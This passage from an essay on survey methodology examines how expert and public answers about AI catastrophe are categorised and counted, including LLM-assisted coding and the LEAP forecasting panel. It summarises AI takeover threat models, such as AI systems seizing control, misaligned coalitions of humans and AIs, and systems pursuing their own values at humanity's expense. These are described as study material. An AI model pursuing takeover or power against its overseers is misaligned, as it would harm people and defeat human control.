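McLean reports Belrose's 1% as the chance of takeover, but Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, says her essay with Quintin Pope puts the risk of human *extinction* from AI at 1%. The two outcomes can differ, since in Filan's scenario AI systems take over and people survive. A database that treated the labels as equivalent would reclassify her estimate without anyone noticing.

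### Four people who would not name one story

Four respondents leaned strongly towards the view that events would be too complicated for a simple story. It is tempting to give them a category of their own, such as "complex chain of events", but they did not say the same thing:

- Turner predicted a combination of shifts in wealth, lost jobs, cheap machine thinking and a gradual loss of human control.
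- Jamie Bernardi, co-founder of the training organisation BlueDot Impact, followed a rule of thumb that AI could destabilise the world, which justified caution whatever form a catastrophe might take.
- Holly Elmore, who ran the US branch of the campaign group Pause AI, cared less about which story was most likely than about the lack of reassuring ones.
- Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, expected the line between misuse and misalignment to blur.

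Only Turner described a chain of events. Bernardi and Elmore explained why they didn't need one, and Ngo objected to the categories. Coding all four answers only as "complex" would hide these differences, along with the job losses and loss of control that Turner named. The label would work better if coders added it to an answer's other codes.

Ngo (2024) develops the objection in a later talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. Ngo points out that people now use AI mostly as a tool, but that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to act by itself. After that instruction, events look much the same as if the AI had decided to act on its own. Ngo would replace both categories with "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders often don't need to know who is in charge of such a group. Its size matters more, because terrorists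 with a bioweapon require different policies from a government with one.

The proposal covers takeovers and coups well but not Hadfield's collapse of trust, in which nobody tries to grab power. A survey that used it also could not show whether experts fear machines more than the people who control them.

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) gives an example that fits three categories. Bob buys an AI system to plan strategy for his business. He suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but his business needs the help. Eventually the systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping 21st-century businesses thriving. This is misuse, because Bob knowingly chose it, and misalignment, because the outcome satisfies the systems' values. It may also be an accident by the legislators who left the decision to him. Grace considers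 this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, so researchers writing a codebook can't dismiss it as a rare exception.

David Krueger of the University of Cambridge, another of the 17, had criticized the usual division of AI risks into accident and misuse a year before his interview. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted it to happen. He thinks most of the risk is structural, like climate change, because people accept some danger to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Several readers replied that "accident" only means that nobody intended the result, and that people often get blamed for accidents. One defended the distinction as simply a matter of whether the developers intended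 the outcome.

That question is clearer than the two labels, but it still has more than two answers. A person can want an outcome, foresee and accept it, or fail to foresee it. Bob belongs in the second group, which Krueger sees as the source of most of the danger.

### Several codes or a list of features

Krueger's interview answer needs two codes, one for a structural cause and one for a takeover as the outcome. He called humanity's failure to solve global coordination problems "the fundamental underlying issue" and said that it would eventually produce something close to the conventional idea of a superintelligence. In the charts in his second post on the interviews, *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, McLean counts each respondent under every theme they raised.

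Describing each answer by its features keeps more of the detail. In 2021, Clarke and Martin similarly separated seven published takeover scenarios by speed, the number of AI systems involved, and the systems' goals. The table uses three features to describe the scenarios above.

| Scenario | Did people intend the outcome? | Speed | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual takeover story | No | Not stated | AI |
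| Turner's North Korea example | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Filan's wildlife preserve | Not stated | Apparently gradual | Several AI systems |
| Belrose's inequality | Not stated | Not stated | A human elite |
| Hadfield's collapse of trust | No | Possibly sudden, like a bank run | Nobody |
| Grace's business example | Foreseen and accepted | Centuries | Several AI systems |

The gaps are useful because they show a coder what the respondent left open. A coder who had to label Belrose's answer "misuse" or "accident" would have to guess at intentions she did not describe. An interviewer who has the features in mind can ask about them. McLean, for example, asked two respondents whether a single AI or several would end up in control, and both considered a single one more likely.

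Features are less convenient for reporting numbers. Three levels of intent, two speeds and three kinds of controller make 18 combinations, and McLean interviewed only 17 people. A team can still report each feature separately, for instance how many respondents described an outcome that somebody intended.

### Different readings of the same two questions

Respondents can also explain their answers in a comment box. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Forty-four replied, or about 38%. The first question asked how likely it was that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The second asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not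 do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answers were about 30% and 40%, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

Several people explained in the comments how they had read a question and what they would have answered on another reading.

| Question | Answer | Reading behind the answer | Answer on another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 15% | Researchers finish their work and hand it to whoever builds the AI | About 30%, if the researchers build the AI themselves |
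| Intentions | 50% | Includes futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI | About 15%, on a narrower reading |
| Intentions | 56% | AI systems do things that are bad for the future | About 38%, on the literal wording |
| Intentions | 96% | Includes deployers who do not care what happens | About 85%, without them |

In the second row, the choice of reading changes the answer by 35 points, more than the median for the whole group. Respondents also disagreed about which question covered a scenario where researchers solve the technical problems but a company ignores their solution. One respondent explicitly counted such cases under the first question, while two others cited them as a reason for giving a higher answer to the second question than to the first.

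The word "drastically" was also unclear. One respondent couldn't tell whether it covered a wonderful future that could have been much better or only a destroyed world, and gave an answer between the two readings. Bensinger considered the loss of 10% of the future's value an existential catastrophe, whereas Ord reserves the term for cases where very little of that value remains. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because most AI catastrophes seemed likely to destroy almost everything, but said afterwards that a number would have been better.

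The averages don't show any of this, or how far apart the groups were. On the second question, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a mean estimate of 80%. Without them, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%. People with high estimates also commented more often, so a codebook built from these comments would reflect the pessimists' scenarios more than everyone else's.

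The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers asked about a broader event that included misuse, but its estimates were lower than those in Bensinger's survey, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Clarke suggested that the wording, chance and Bensinger's affiliation might all have contributed. Only 1 of the 43 people who gave an affiliation in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with 5 of 27 in Bensinger's. Bensinger pointed out that the 2020 respondents chose from a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make low answers seem normal. But the middle option on that list was 20%, so a pull towards the middle does not explain a median of 10%.

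### What interviews add and what they cost

An interviewer can notice misunderstandings like these in time to clear them up. McLean's respondents often told him that his definition of human-level AI was bad and answered a question they preferred, and he could note the change. But he also altered his questions during the project and did not always word them the same way. He acknowledges that people were often answering slightly different questions, which makes the counts hard to compare even within one small study.

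McLean chose interviewees for their seniority, for a diversity of opinions and backgrounds, and for how easily he could reach them. All of them accepted to some extent that AI is an existential risk. He approached people at MIRI, but none were available, and Bensinger's results suggest that their absence matters. One reader objected in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Big Picture AI Safety* that the list over-represented leading AI companies and people close to the funder Open Philanthropy. Another doubted that "representative" meant anything here, since one could sample everyone who has worked on AI safety, or give more weight to people who are influential or whose judgement one trusts.

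The choice of guests matters less for finding categories than for counting how many experts hold each view. The conversation with Hadfield shows that a list without institutional collapse is incomplete, even if her view is unusual. But the seventeen conversations cannot show how common that view is, and with different guests, the number who accepted takeover might have been three or twelve instead of seven.

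The interviewer can also influence which stories people tell. McLean often had to push respondents for anything concrete, asking for "some plausible-sounding vignette". Takeover is the best-known story in the field, so it is easy to offer when someone insists on an example. A story given under pressure shows what the respondent can imagine, which may not be what they expect, and each added detail makes the exact story less likely to come true. Coders can allow for this if the transcript shows which scenarios came up before the push and which came after. Bernardi and Elmore gave no definite scenario even when pushed, but they did explain why they had none. In a written survey, both might have left the box empty.

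## Sorting answers about human extinction with a language model

Sorting thousands of free-text survey answers takes far more work than closely reading seventeen interviews, which one person can do. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) partly used a language model to sort answers about how humanity might die out. They surveyed the public rather than experts, so the study is relevant here for its method. A team could sort experts' answers this way too, although experts tend to write longer and more complicated ones.

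### From 1,452 people to twenty categories

The research group Rethink Priorities had left an open question about extinction out of its large regular survey because of the time and cost of coding the answers. Elsey and Moss, who work there, ran a smaller survey between 31 July and 2 August 2024, asking adults living in Great Britain to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. Of the 1,496 people who started it, 1,452 remained after quality checks.

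The codebook had 18 categories of risk, plus "other" and a category for nonsense. Elsey and Moss based the categories on a pilot of the same question, earlier research on which extinction risks people perceive, and the answers themselves. Most definitions list what to include or leave out. "Robots" counts as AI, but "technology" alone counts as general technology. Rising sea levels go under climate change and drought goes under famine. "Diseases" counts as pandemics unless the respondent names something like cancer.

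These notes are enough to classify most answers of one or two words, but not answers that combine categories. For example, "AI launches nuclear weapons" fits both the AI and nuclear categories, and the definitions contain no rule for choosing between them.

The researchers sent each distinct answer to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which assigned a category and rated how well the answer fitted it. The model then received the answer again, with the chosen category and its definition, and rated whether the choice was appropriate. The researchers sorted the answers by category and rating, and a human coder confirmed or changed each label. Sorting speeds up this check because a coder who sees many variants of "climate change" in a row can quickly spot an answer that doesn't belong.

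Each distinct answer went to the model only once, so identical answers always got the same label. That makes the coding consistent, but if forty people write "technology taking over", one wrong decision puts all forty mentions in the wrong category.

Elsey and Moss describe the model's choices as "very good", but they had not fully assessed this formally and so considered the manual check necessary. The human coder saw the model's label before deciding, which makes it easy to accept a category one would not have picked unprompted. This is unlikely with an answer like "asteroid", but more likely with an expert's paragraph about collapsing markets and a war.

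### Open answers compared with lists

After weighting the sample to match the population, Elsey and Moss estimate that 58% of British adults would name climate change, the most common answer. Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction came next with 42%, then pandemics (37%), cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%), natural disasters (10%) and AI (9%). They note that these shares don't show how likely anyone considered each cause.

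Merging categories changes which one ranks first, with 75% of people mentioning war or weapons of mass destruction and 65% mentioning climate change or other environmental problems. At least 33% of people must therefore have mentioned war without naming such weapons. The combined figures are close to the sums of the separate ones, because people who wrote "nuclear war" seldom also wrote "war" as another of their three answers.

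The same two researchers had already tried a closed list in an April 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, where 2,444 US adults picked the single most likely cause of extinction. Only 4% picked AI. A team member noted in the comments that AI could be many people's second choice, which this format did not record. A closer comparison is YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase ...* (2023), a British poll in which people could choose up to three causes from a list.

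| Share of people, in % | Open question, Britain 2024, three answers | List, Britain 2023, up to three choices | List, US 2023, one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58 | 38 | 27 |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42 | 55 | 42 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 29 | 8 |
| Asteroids (open question: all cosmic events) | 25 | 20 | 9 |
| AI | 9 | 17 | 4 |

The British columns need adjusting before they are compared, because nearly everyone who got the open question wrote three answers, whereas Elsey and Moss infer from YouGov's percentages that most people chose about two from its list. Dividing the open-question percentages by three and YouGov's by two gives a rough share of all mentions. Climate change then accounts for about 19% of mentions in both surveys, so the 20-point gap between them largely disappears. AI accounts for 3% of mentions in the open version and 8.5% on the list.

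Nuclear war also makes up a larger share of mentions when people choose from a list, about 28% compared with 14% in the open survey. But many people in the open survey just wrote "war", and those answers together with nuclear war account for 25%. AI has no similar category that could explain its gap, unless a great many people wrote only "technology". Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or that they think of it and worry about looking silly. Listing AI as an option solves both problems. The first explanation resembles what happened with the invention of the computer in Schuman and Scott's experiment.

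Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a different result from four hand-coded survey rounds in the United States, each asking about 300 people a nearly identical open question. The share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. The 24% is higher than the 16% who chose robots or AI from a list in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so a list does not always produce the larger number. The Observatory's coding rule is also broader than the British one, since it counts "computers" as AI. The survey's author calls the method rough and trusts the trend more than the 24%.

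### Why a rare category suffers most

A coder, human or machine, can make two kinds of mistake about a category. *Sensitivity*, written *s*, is the share of answers belonging in the category that the coder puts there. *Specificity*, *c*, is the share of all other answers that the coder correctly leaves out. If *p* is the true share of answers in the category, the share the coder reports is

q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

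The first term represents the answers correctly included, and the second represents those wrongly included. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this expression for language models that grade other models' work, but the algebra is the same for survey answers.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers (3%) really describe extinction through AI, and a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. It correctly labels 24 of the 30 and wrongly adds about 19 (2%) of the other 970. It therefore puts about 43 answers (4.3%) in the category, and about 45% of those labels are wrong. Yet the model classifies about 97.5% of all answers correctly, and its kappa against the correct codes is 0.64, which many researchers would accept.

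The same model does quite different damage to common and rare categories:

| True share | Reported share | Labelled answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 71% |
| 3% | 4.3% | 45% |
| 9% | 9.0% | 20% |
| 58% | 47.2% | 2% |

Rare categories grow because there are so many other answers that can be wrongly put in them. Common categories shrink because the fifth of their answers that the model misses outnumber the ones it wrongly adds. The two kinds of mistake cancel out for a category containing about 9% of answers. The British figure for AI is 9%, so a coder of this quality could have got the percentage right even if a fifth of the answers under "AI" belonged elsewhere. That would be a problem for someone reading those answers to learn what people fear about AI, though not for someone who only wanted the percentage.

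### Undoing the error

Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, the true share is (0.0434 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0234 / 0.78 = 3%. This calculation gives how many answers there should have been, but doesn't identify which of the 43 are wrong.

In practice nobody knows *s* and *c*, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration sample of items that people have also coded and puts the estimates into the formula. This method is fragile when the category is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives realistic numbers from a different task, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. People had coded 164 pairs. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and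 wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94, so its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968.

If a model with these error rates had coded the London survey of AI researchers and its share for existential risk had been 3.4%, the same as the human coder's, the corrected share would be about 0.2%. The corrected share would be 2.7% if the model had wrongly accepted one of the 94 items instead of three, and negative if it had wrongly accepted four. The same model could make any of these numbers of mistakes by chance. If its true specificity is 0.968, a sample of 94 will contain one mistake or none about a fifth of the time, and four or more about a third of the time.

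The study's procedure sets the corrected share to zero whenever the reported share falls below 3.2%, the model's estimated rate of false positives. It also recalculates the result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates and samples, so the published interval reflects uncertainty in both. An interval calculated this way would often start at zero for a category with 3% of the answers.

Sensitivity matters less here. In the invented example, lowering *s* from 0.80 to 0.60 raises the corrected share only from 3% to 4%. A team that wants to measure a rare scenario should therefore mostly check answers that do *not* describe it. The correction also becomes unstable when *s* + *c* is close to 1, because the coder's labels are then little better than guesses.

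A further assumption is that the error rates are the same everywhere. Researchers can't safely reuse error rates from another survey, or even another question in the same survey. Even within one question, a model may correctly classify answers that say "killer robots" but misclassify one that mentions Skynet only to dismiss it.

### How closely models match human coders

*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on German answers about why people take part in surveys. It concluded that coding by such models could produce very different results from human coding. An earlier British study had found language models much better than established software at sorting answers about the country's most important problem into more than 50 categories. The German paper suggests that the findings differ because of the topic and possibly the language. Expert scenarios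 for AI catastrophe are probably closer to the German case, since the categories are specialised and respondents use words like "alignment" in several senses.

Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, had GPT-5.4 invent its own categories for 903 answers to six questions in a survey of European PhD students. Kappa can't compare two coders who use different categories, so Bergmann and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two coders agree, across all pairs of answers, on whether the two answers belong together. A value of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

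The average was 0.61 for detailed codes and 0.54 for the broader themes built from them. But the results for codes ranged from 0.35, on how to improve students' finances, to 0.85, on whether they had anything to add. With a range this wide, the average is little help to a team that needs to predict the result for a single question.

Bergmann and colleagues consider the agreement of 0.61 close to human consistency, which they put at 0.68. The second figure measures how well each person's codes matched that same person's themes. Agreement between two people would be a more useful comparison, but the study doesn't measure it because only one person coded each question.

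*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a more telling test for rare categories. The researchers studied whether stories about people's own lives make distant policy risks feel closer, and asked participants afterwards what had and hadn't worked. GPT-4.1-mini searched 1,264 of these free-text answers and found signs in 10.3% that the participant had made up their mind beforehand. Two people had developed the codebook over three practice rounds and then separately coded 200 new answers without seeing the model's labels.

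| Kappa | All 200 answers | The 100 drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A and rater B | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Model and rater A | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Model and rater B | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The other 100 answers included 55 that an earlier version of the prompt had flagged. Ashkinaze and colleagues added them because a random sample would contain too few positive cases, but they acknowledge that choosing answers by a model's label can inflate agreement with the model. On the random half, the model's agreement with the raters fell from excellent to acceptable, although raw agreement was still 93% and 95%. This half has only 9 to 13 positive cases per rater, so the uncertainty is large, with an interval of 0.39 to 0.93 for the model and rater A.

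The published counts are enough to calculate the model's error rates on the random half. If rater A is correct, the model found 7 of the 9 positive answers and wrongly marked 3 of the 91 negative answers as positive, so *s* is 0.78 and *c* is 0.97. If rater B is correct, it found 8 of 13 and wrongly marked 2 of 87, so *s* is 0.62 and *c* is 0.98. Correcting the 10.3% gives 9.4% with rater A as the standard and 13.5% with rater B. The formula assumes that the standard is correct, but here the result depends on which rater is used, even though both were careful and wrote the codebook together.

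Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that such disagreements usually come from the texts and the rules. The three researchers and 13 models applied the same codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. None of the texts were survey answers, and every task was a yes-or-no decision. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the humans, and a clearer codebook improved agreement for both. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) found similar agreement with 22 categories of research papers. Kappa was 0.62 between two people and 0.64 to 0.80 between the model and each of them.

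This supports Baden and colleagues' view that coders can disagree without either being wrong. It also suggests a practical approach in which several models code every answer and people read the ones on which the models differ. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three language models independently coded 756 survey answers. They gave identical sets of codes to 445 (58.9%), which the researchers accepted directly.

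The researchers stress that agreement between models shows reliability, not validity. Models could misinterpret "misuse" in the same way, and nobody would then check the affected answers. Newer models will presumably make fewer plain errors than GPT-4o-mini, but only the codebook can settle whether a war that AI helped to start counts as an AI catastrophe.

### Combining hand-coded answers with machine labels

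A team can remove the machine's bias without estimating sensitivity or specificity at all. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method called PPI++, short for an improved form of prediction-powered inference. People code a random sample of the answers, and the model codes everything, including that sample. In words,

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the rest − model's share in the sample)

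Suppose people code 300 of 3,000 answers and find the rare scenario in 9 of them (3.0%). The model assigns 14 of the same 300 answers (4.7%) to that scenario, and 4.3% of the remaining 2,700. If the difference between the model's two rates is given a weight λ of 0.5, the estimate is 3.0 + 0.5 × (4.3 − 4.7) = 2.8%.

The model assigns the scenario to too many answers, but on average this raises both of its shares equally, so the error cancels out in the subtraction. The model's share is slightly higher in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the random draw contained slightly too many cases, so the estimate moves down a little. The weight λ determines how much this difference changes the estimate, and the method chooses λ to make the result as precise as possible. At λ = 0, the machine labels have no influence.

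The method works only if the hand-coded answers are a random sample, and its results depend on the human coders' judgments, so Ashkinaze and colleagues' two raters would still get different results. The gain can also be modest. With the error rates from the invented example (0.80 and 0.98) and a true share of 3%, the best λ reduces the standard error from about 1.0 to 0.8 percentage points, equivalent to hand-coding roughly 490 answers instead of 300. A survey of 75 experts doesn't need the method, because someone can read all the answers in an afternoon. It starts to be worthwhile at about the size of the London survey, whose team coded 3,718 answers by hand.

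### New categories from what does not fit

So far the categories have stayed fixed while the model sorted. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used the sorting to find gaps in an existing list. They studied the workplace risks of AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with some independence. They took 2,078 job tasks, such as a nurse diagnosing acute conditions, from a US government database and had GPT-4o-mini write up to five risk scenarios for each, producing 8,356 in total. They added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study of agents' behaviour.

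The researchers started with a published taxonomy of generative AI risks that had 12 categories and 48 subcategories. GPT-4o-mini matched each generated scenario to the closest entry or marked it as unmatched, and the researchers did the same by hand for the real cases. They then looked for recurring themes among the unmatched scenarios. If a theme fitted inside an existing category, they added it as a new subcategory; otherwise, they made it a new category. After they sharpened the definitions, the taxonomy had 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

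Martin did much the same by hand with the "other" answers from the 2020 survey. In both cases the outcome depends on how loosely answers are matched. A model that has to find the closest entry will usually find one, so it can put a new kind of risk in an old category instead of leaving it unmatched.

La Malfa and colleagues' own test shows how easily that happens. They asked 26 workers to classify scenarios with three different taxonomies, with the option to choose "no good fit". With one of the older taxonomies, workers found a fitting category 96.9% of the time, almost as often as with the new list (97.7%). But 52% of those classifications went into a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". This category worked as a catch-all even though it wasn't called "other", and counting unmatched answers would not have revealed the problem.

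The largest categories in the new taxonomy were erroneous actions by agents, with 30.6% of the generated scenarios, and the erosion of workers' skills and oversight, with 21.3%. These percentages describe the output of one model that received the same instructions 2,078 times. In a survey of experts, they would be shares of people or answers, and readers could learn something from them about what experts have in mind. La Malfa and colleagues warn that the frequencies describe only their collection of scenarios, not how often the risks occur, and that the choice of tasks, prompt and model may have affected the frequencies.

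The large number of scenarios also adds much less information than it seems to. Surveying 8,356 people separately averages out random differences between them and makes the percentages precise, but generating more scenarios with one model doesn't average out that model's own tendencies. The scenarios also have no probabilities attached, so the corpus could not supply the conditional probabilities that the 2020 survey collected. The prompt included instructions to consider technical failures, human interaction and wider social effects, so it is unsurprising that the results cover all three. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and sorted the scenarios, which probably made the matching easier than it would be with experts' terse or rambling answers.

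Forty-five workers rated a sample of 450 scenarios from their own occupations, giving them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. Plausible scenarios can reveal gaps in a list of categories, because a category is worth having if even one credible scenario fits nowhere else, but they don't show that the list is complete. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell under "geopolitical and security risks", a category that the researchers could add only because real incidents required it. Only 0.4% fell under risks to the functioning of society, a share that La Malfa and colleagues attribute to having asked about one job task at a time.

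## A 2026 forecasting panel and the question of what AI caused

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks experts for probabilities and their reasons in the same survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, held the ninth round, or wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and devoted it to major risks from AI. Based on the median expert's answers, AI would account for about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century if it progresses rapidly. But experts had to decide for themselves which catastrophes to attribute to AI, and their written reasons suggest that they used different criteria.

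### Probabilities with reasons attached

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the US public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Not everyone answers every wave, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) is based on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

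Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, and experts receive about $167 for completing it. They explain each forecast in plain text, in 92 words on average. Human judges and language models score the explanations, and the best ones win prizes. The institute keeps the scoring criteria secret so that experts can't tailor their explanations to them. Even so, the prizes may encourage experts to write down the argument that sounds best, even if a different one led them to their forecast.

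The institute summarises the explanations by comparing experts who gave high forecasts with those who gave low ones. The Wave 2 report describes what "many", "several" or "a few" in each group argued and adds quotations. This is a good way to find out why experts disagree, but readers can't tell how many hold each view.

In the panel's first wave, respondents described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. The institute used these answers to build a list of options, including "shallow reasoning" and the lack of long-term memory. In the second wave, it asked what percentage of the experts would consider each one a serious limitation in 2030.

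### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

Respondents in Wave 9 estimated how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031.

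The forecasters most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate weaponisation of AI. The institute does not say in its summary whether forecasters picked these types from a list or someone coded them from the explanations, and either method could have affected the ranking.

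The types overlap in either case. Most cyberattacks are deliberate, so a criminal gang's use of AI to shut down a power grid fits both "cyberattacks" and "deliberate weaponisation". Harm from military systems can also be deliberate or accidental, since people can use them as weapons or they can fire by mistake. If a coder sorted the same expectations by intent, deliberate harm might well come first and infrastructure errors second.

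The event definition also combines very different outcomes. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody counts, and so does a crash that kills 50 people and costs little. (In the survey of 272 experts that the University of Queensland (2026) describes, losses above $100 billion count as a catastrophe.) An air strike that soldiers planned with AI might count too, unless the detailed criteria exclude it. Armed forces already plan strikes with AI, so anyone who read the question that broadly should have answered close to 100%.

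The ranking of types applies only to events of this size. A faulty control system could easily kill 50 people, but it's much harder to see how it could kill hundreds of millions. The ranking therefore doesn't show which routes to a global catastrophe are most likely.

### The death of one person in ten

For the larger catastrophe, the institute asked about a five-year period in which more than 10% of the people alive at the start die. Taken literally, this includes ordinary deaths. About 60 million people die each year, which adds up to nearly 4% of the world's population over five years, so a disaster would only have to kill a little over 6% more. Most forecasters probably ignored ordinary deaths and thought of a disaster that kills 10% by itself.

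The definition counts only deaths, so it excludes futures like Filan's wildlife preserve or Belrose's permanent inequality. The panel also answered a separate question about democracy. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today.

Experts gave probabilities under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table also includes medians from forecasts that did not assume a scenario, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A dash marks figures that appear in neither summary.

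| Median expert's probability, in % | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| AI-related catastrophe, rapid progress | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| AI-related catastrophe, no scenario | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Catastrophe from any cause, rapid progress | – | – | 15 |
| Catastrophe from any cause, no scenario | – | 4.2 | 10 |

The institute describes the forecast risk as roughly five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the median rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their explanations that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

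The panel's own forecasts of AI progress are unreliable weights for combining the two scenarios, because the survey asked experts to predict other panelists' views. The first report on the panel gave the average expert's chance of rapid progress as 23%, but the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23% of panelists to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that many respondents probably misread the question as well, because it was long and complicated. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description, including in *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

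To find AI's share of the risk, the institute divided each expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by that expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share by 2100 was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Calculating each expert's share first avoids the errors that come from dividing one median by another, although dividing the medians for rapid progress (10% by 15%) also gives 67%.

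The other third is slightly less than the risk from everything else, because both an AI and a non-AI catastrophe could happen before 2100. If an expert gives 10% to AI and 15% to any cause, and considers AI and non-AI catastrophes independent, the chance of a non-AI catastrophe is 5.6%, not the 5% left over. This difference matters much less than which catastrophes the expert included in the 10%.

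### A pandemic that fits two categories

Suppose attackers use AI to help design a pathogen, then release it and kill more than 10% of humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes biological weapons made with AI's help among the scenarios for an AI catastrophe. A specialist in infectious diseases might just as reasonably call the event a pandemic and classify it as biological.

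In this invented example, an expert gives these probabilities for the period to 2100: 3% for AI systems that take control and kill people, 4% for a pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI, 2% for a natural pandemic, and 3% for nuclear war. At most one of these events can happen, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Probability by 2100, in % | AI-designed pathogen under AI | Under biology | Under both |
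|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Biology | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Sum of the categories** | **12** | **12** | **16** |
| **Chance of any catastrophe** | **12** | **12** | **12** |

Filing the pandemic under biology makes biology the largest category and reduces AI's share from 58% to 25%. The chance of a catastrophe from any cause stays at 12%. In a survey that covered only AI catastrophes, however, the same decision would cut the total from 7% to 3%.

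Filing it under both describes the event best, but counts the 4% twice, so the categories add up to 16%. Published forecasts can easily lead to the same double counting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents a dashboard of language models' forecasts that lists total catastrophic risk, AI-related catastrophes, biorisk and cyber risk separately. A higher chance of an AI-designed pandemic could raise the first three at once.

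In Wave 9, the experts made this classification themselves before they gave a number. If five experts all hold the beliefs in the example, and three classify the pandemic as biological while two classify it as AI, the median for AI is 3%. If one of the three switches to AI, the median becomes 7%, although all five still expect the same future.

### Three rules for what AI caused

Experts can attribute a catastrophe to AI if AI directly caused it, if it would not have happened without AI, or if AI contributed to it in some way. The next table applies each rule to a finer breakdown of the same expert's 12%.

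| Scenario | Probability, in % | Direct cause | Necessary cause | Contributing factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take control and kill people | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attackers release a pathogen they could not have made without AI | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attackers release a pathogen they would have made anyway, but AI saves them time | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| A natural pandemic kills over 10% of humanity, and bad medical advice from AI adds to the deaths | 1 | No | No | Yes |
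| A natural pandemic in which AI plays no part | 1 | No | No | No |
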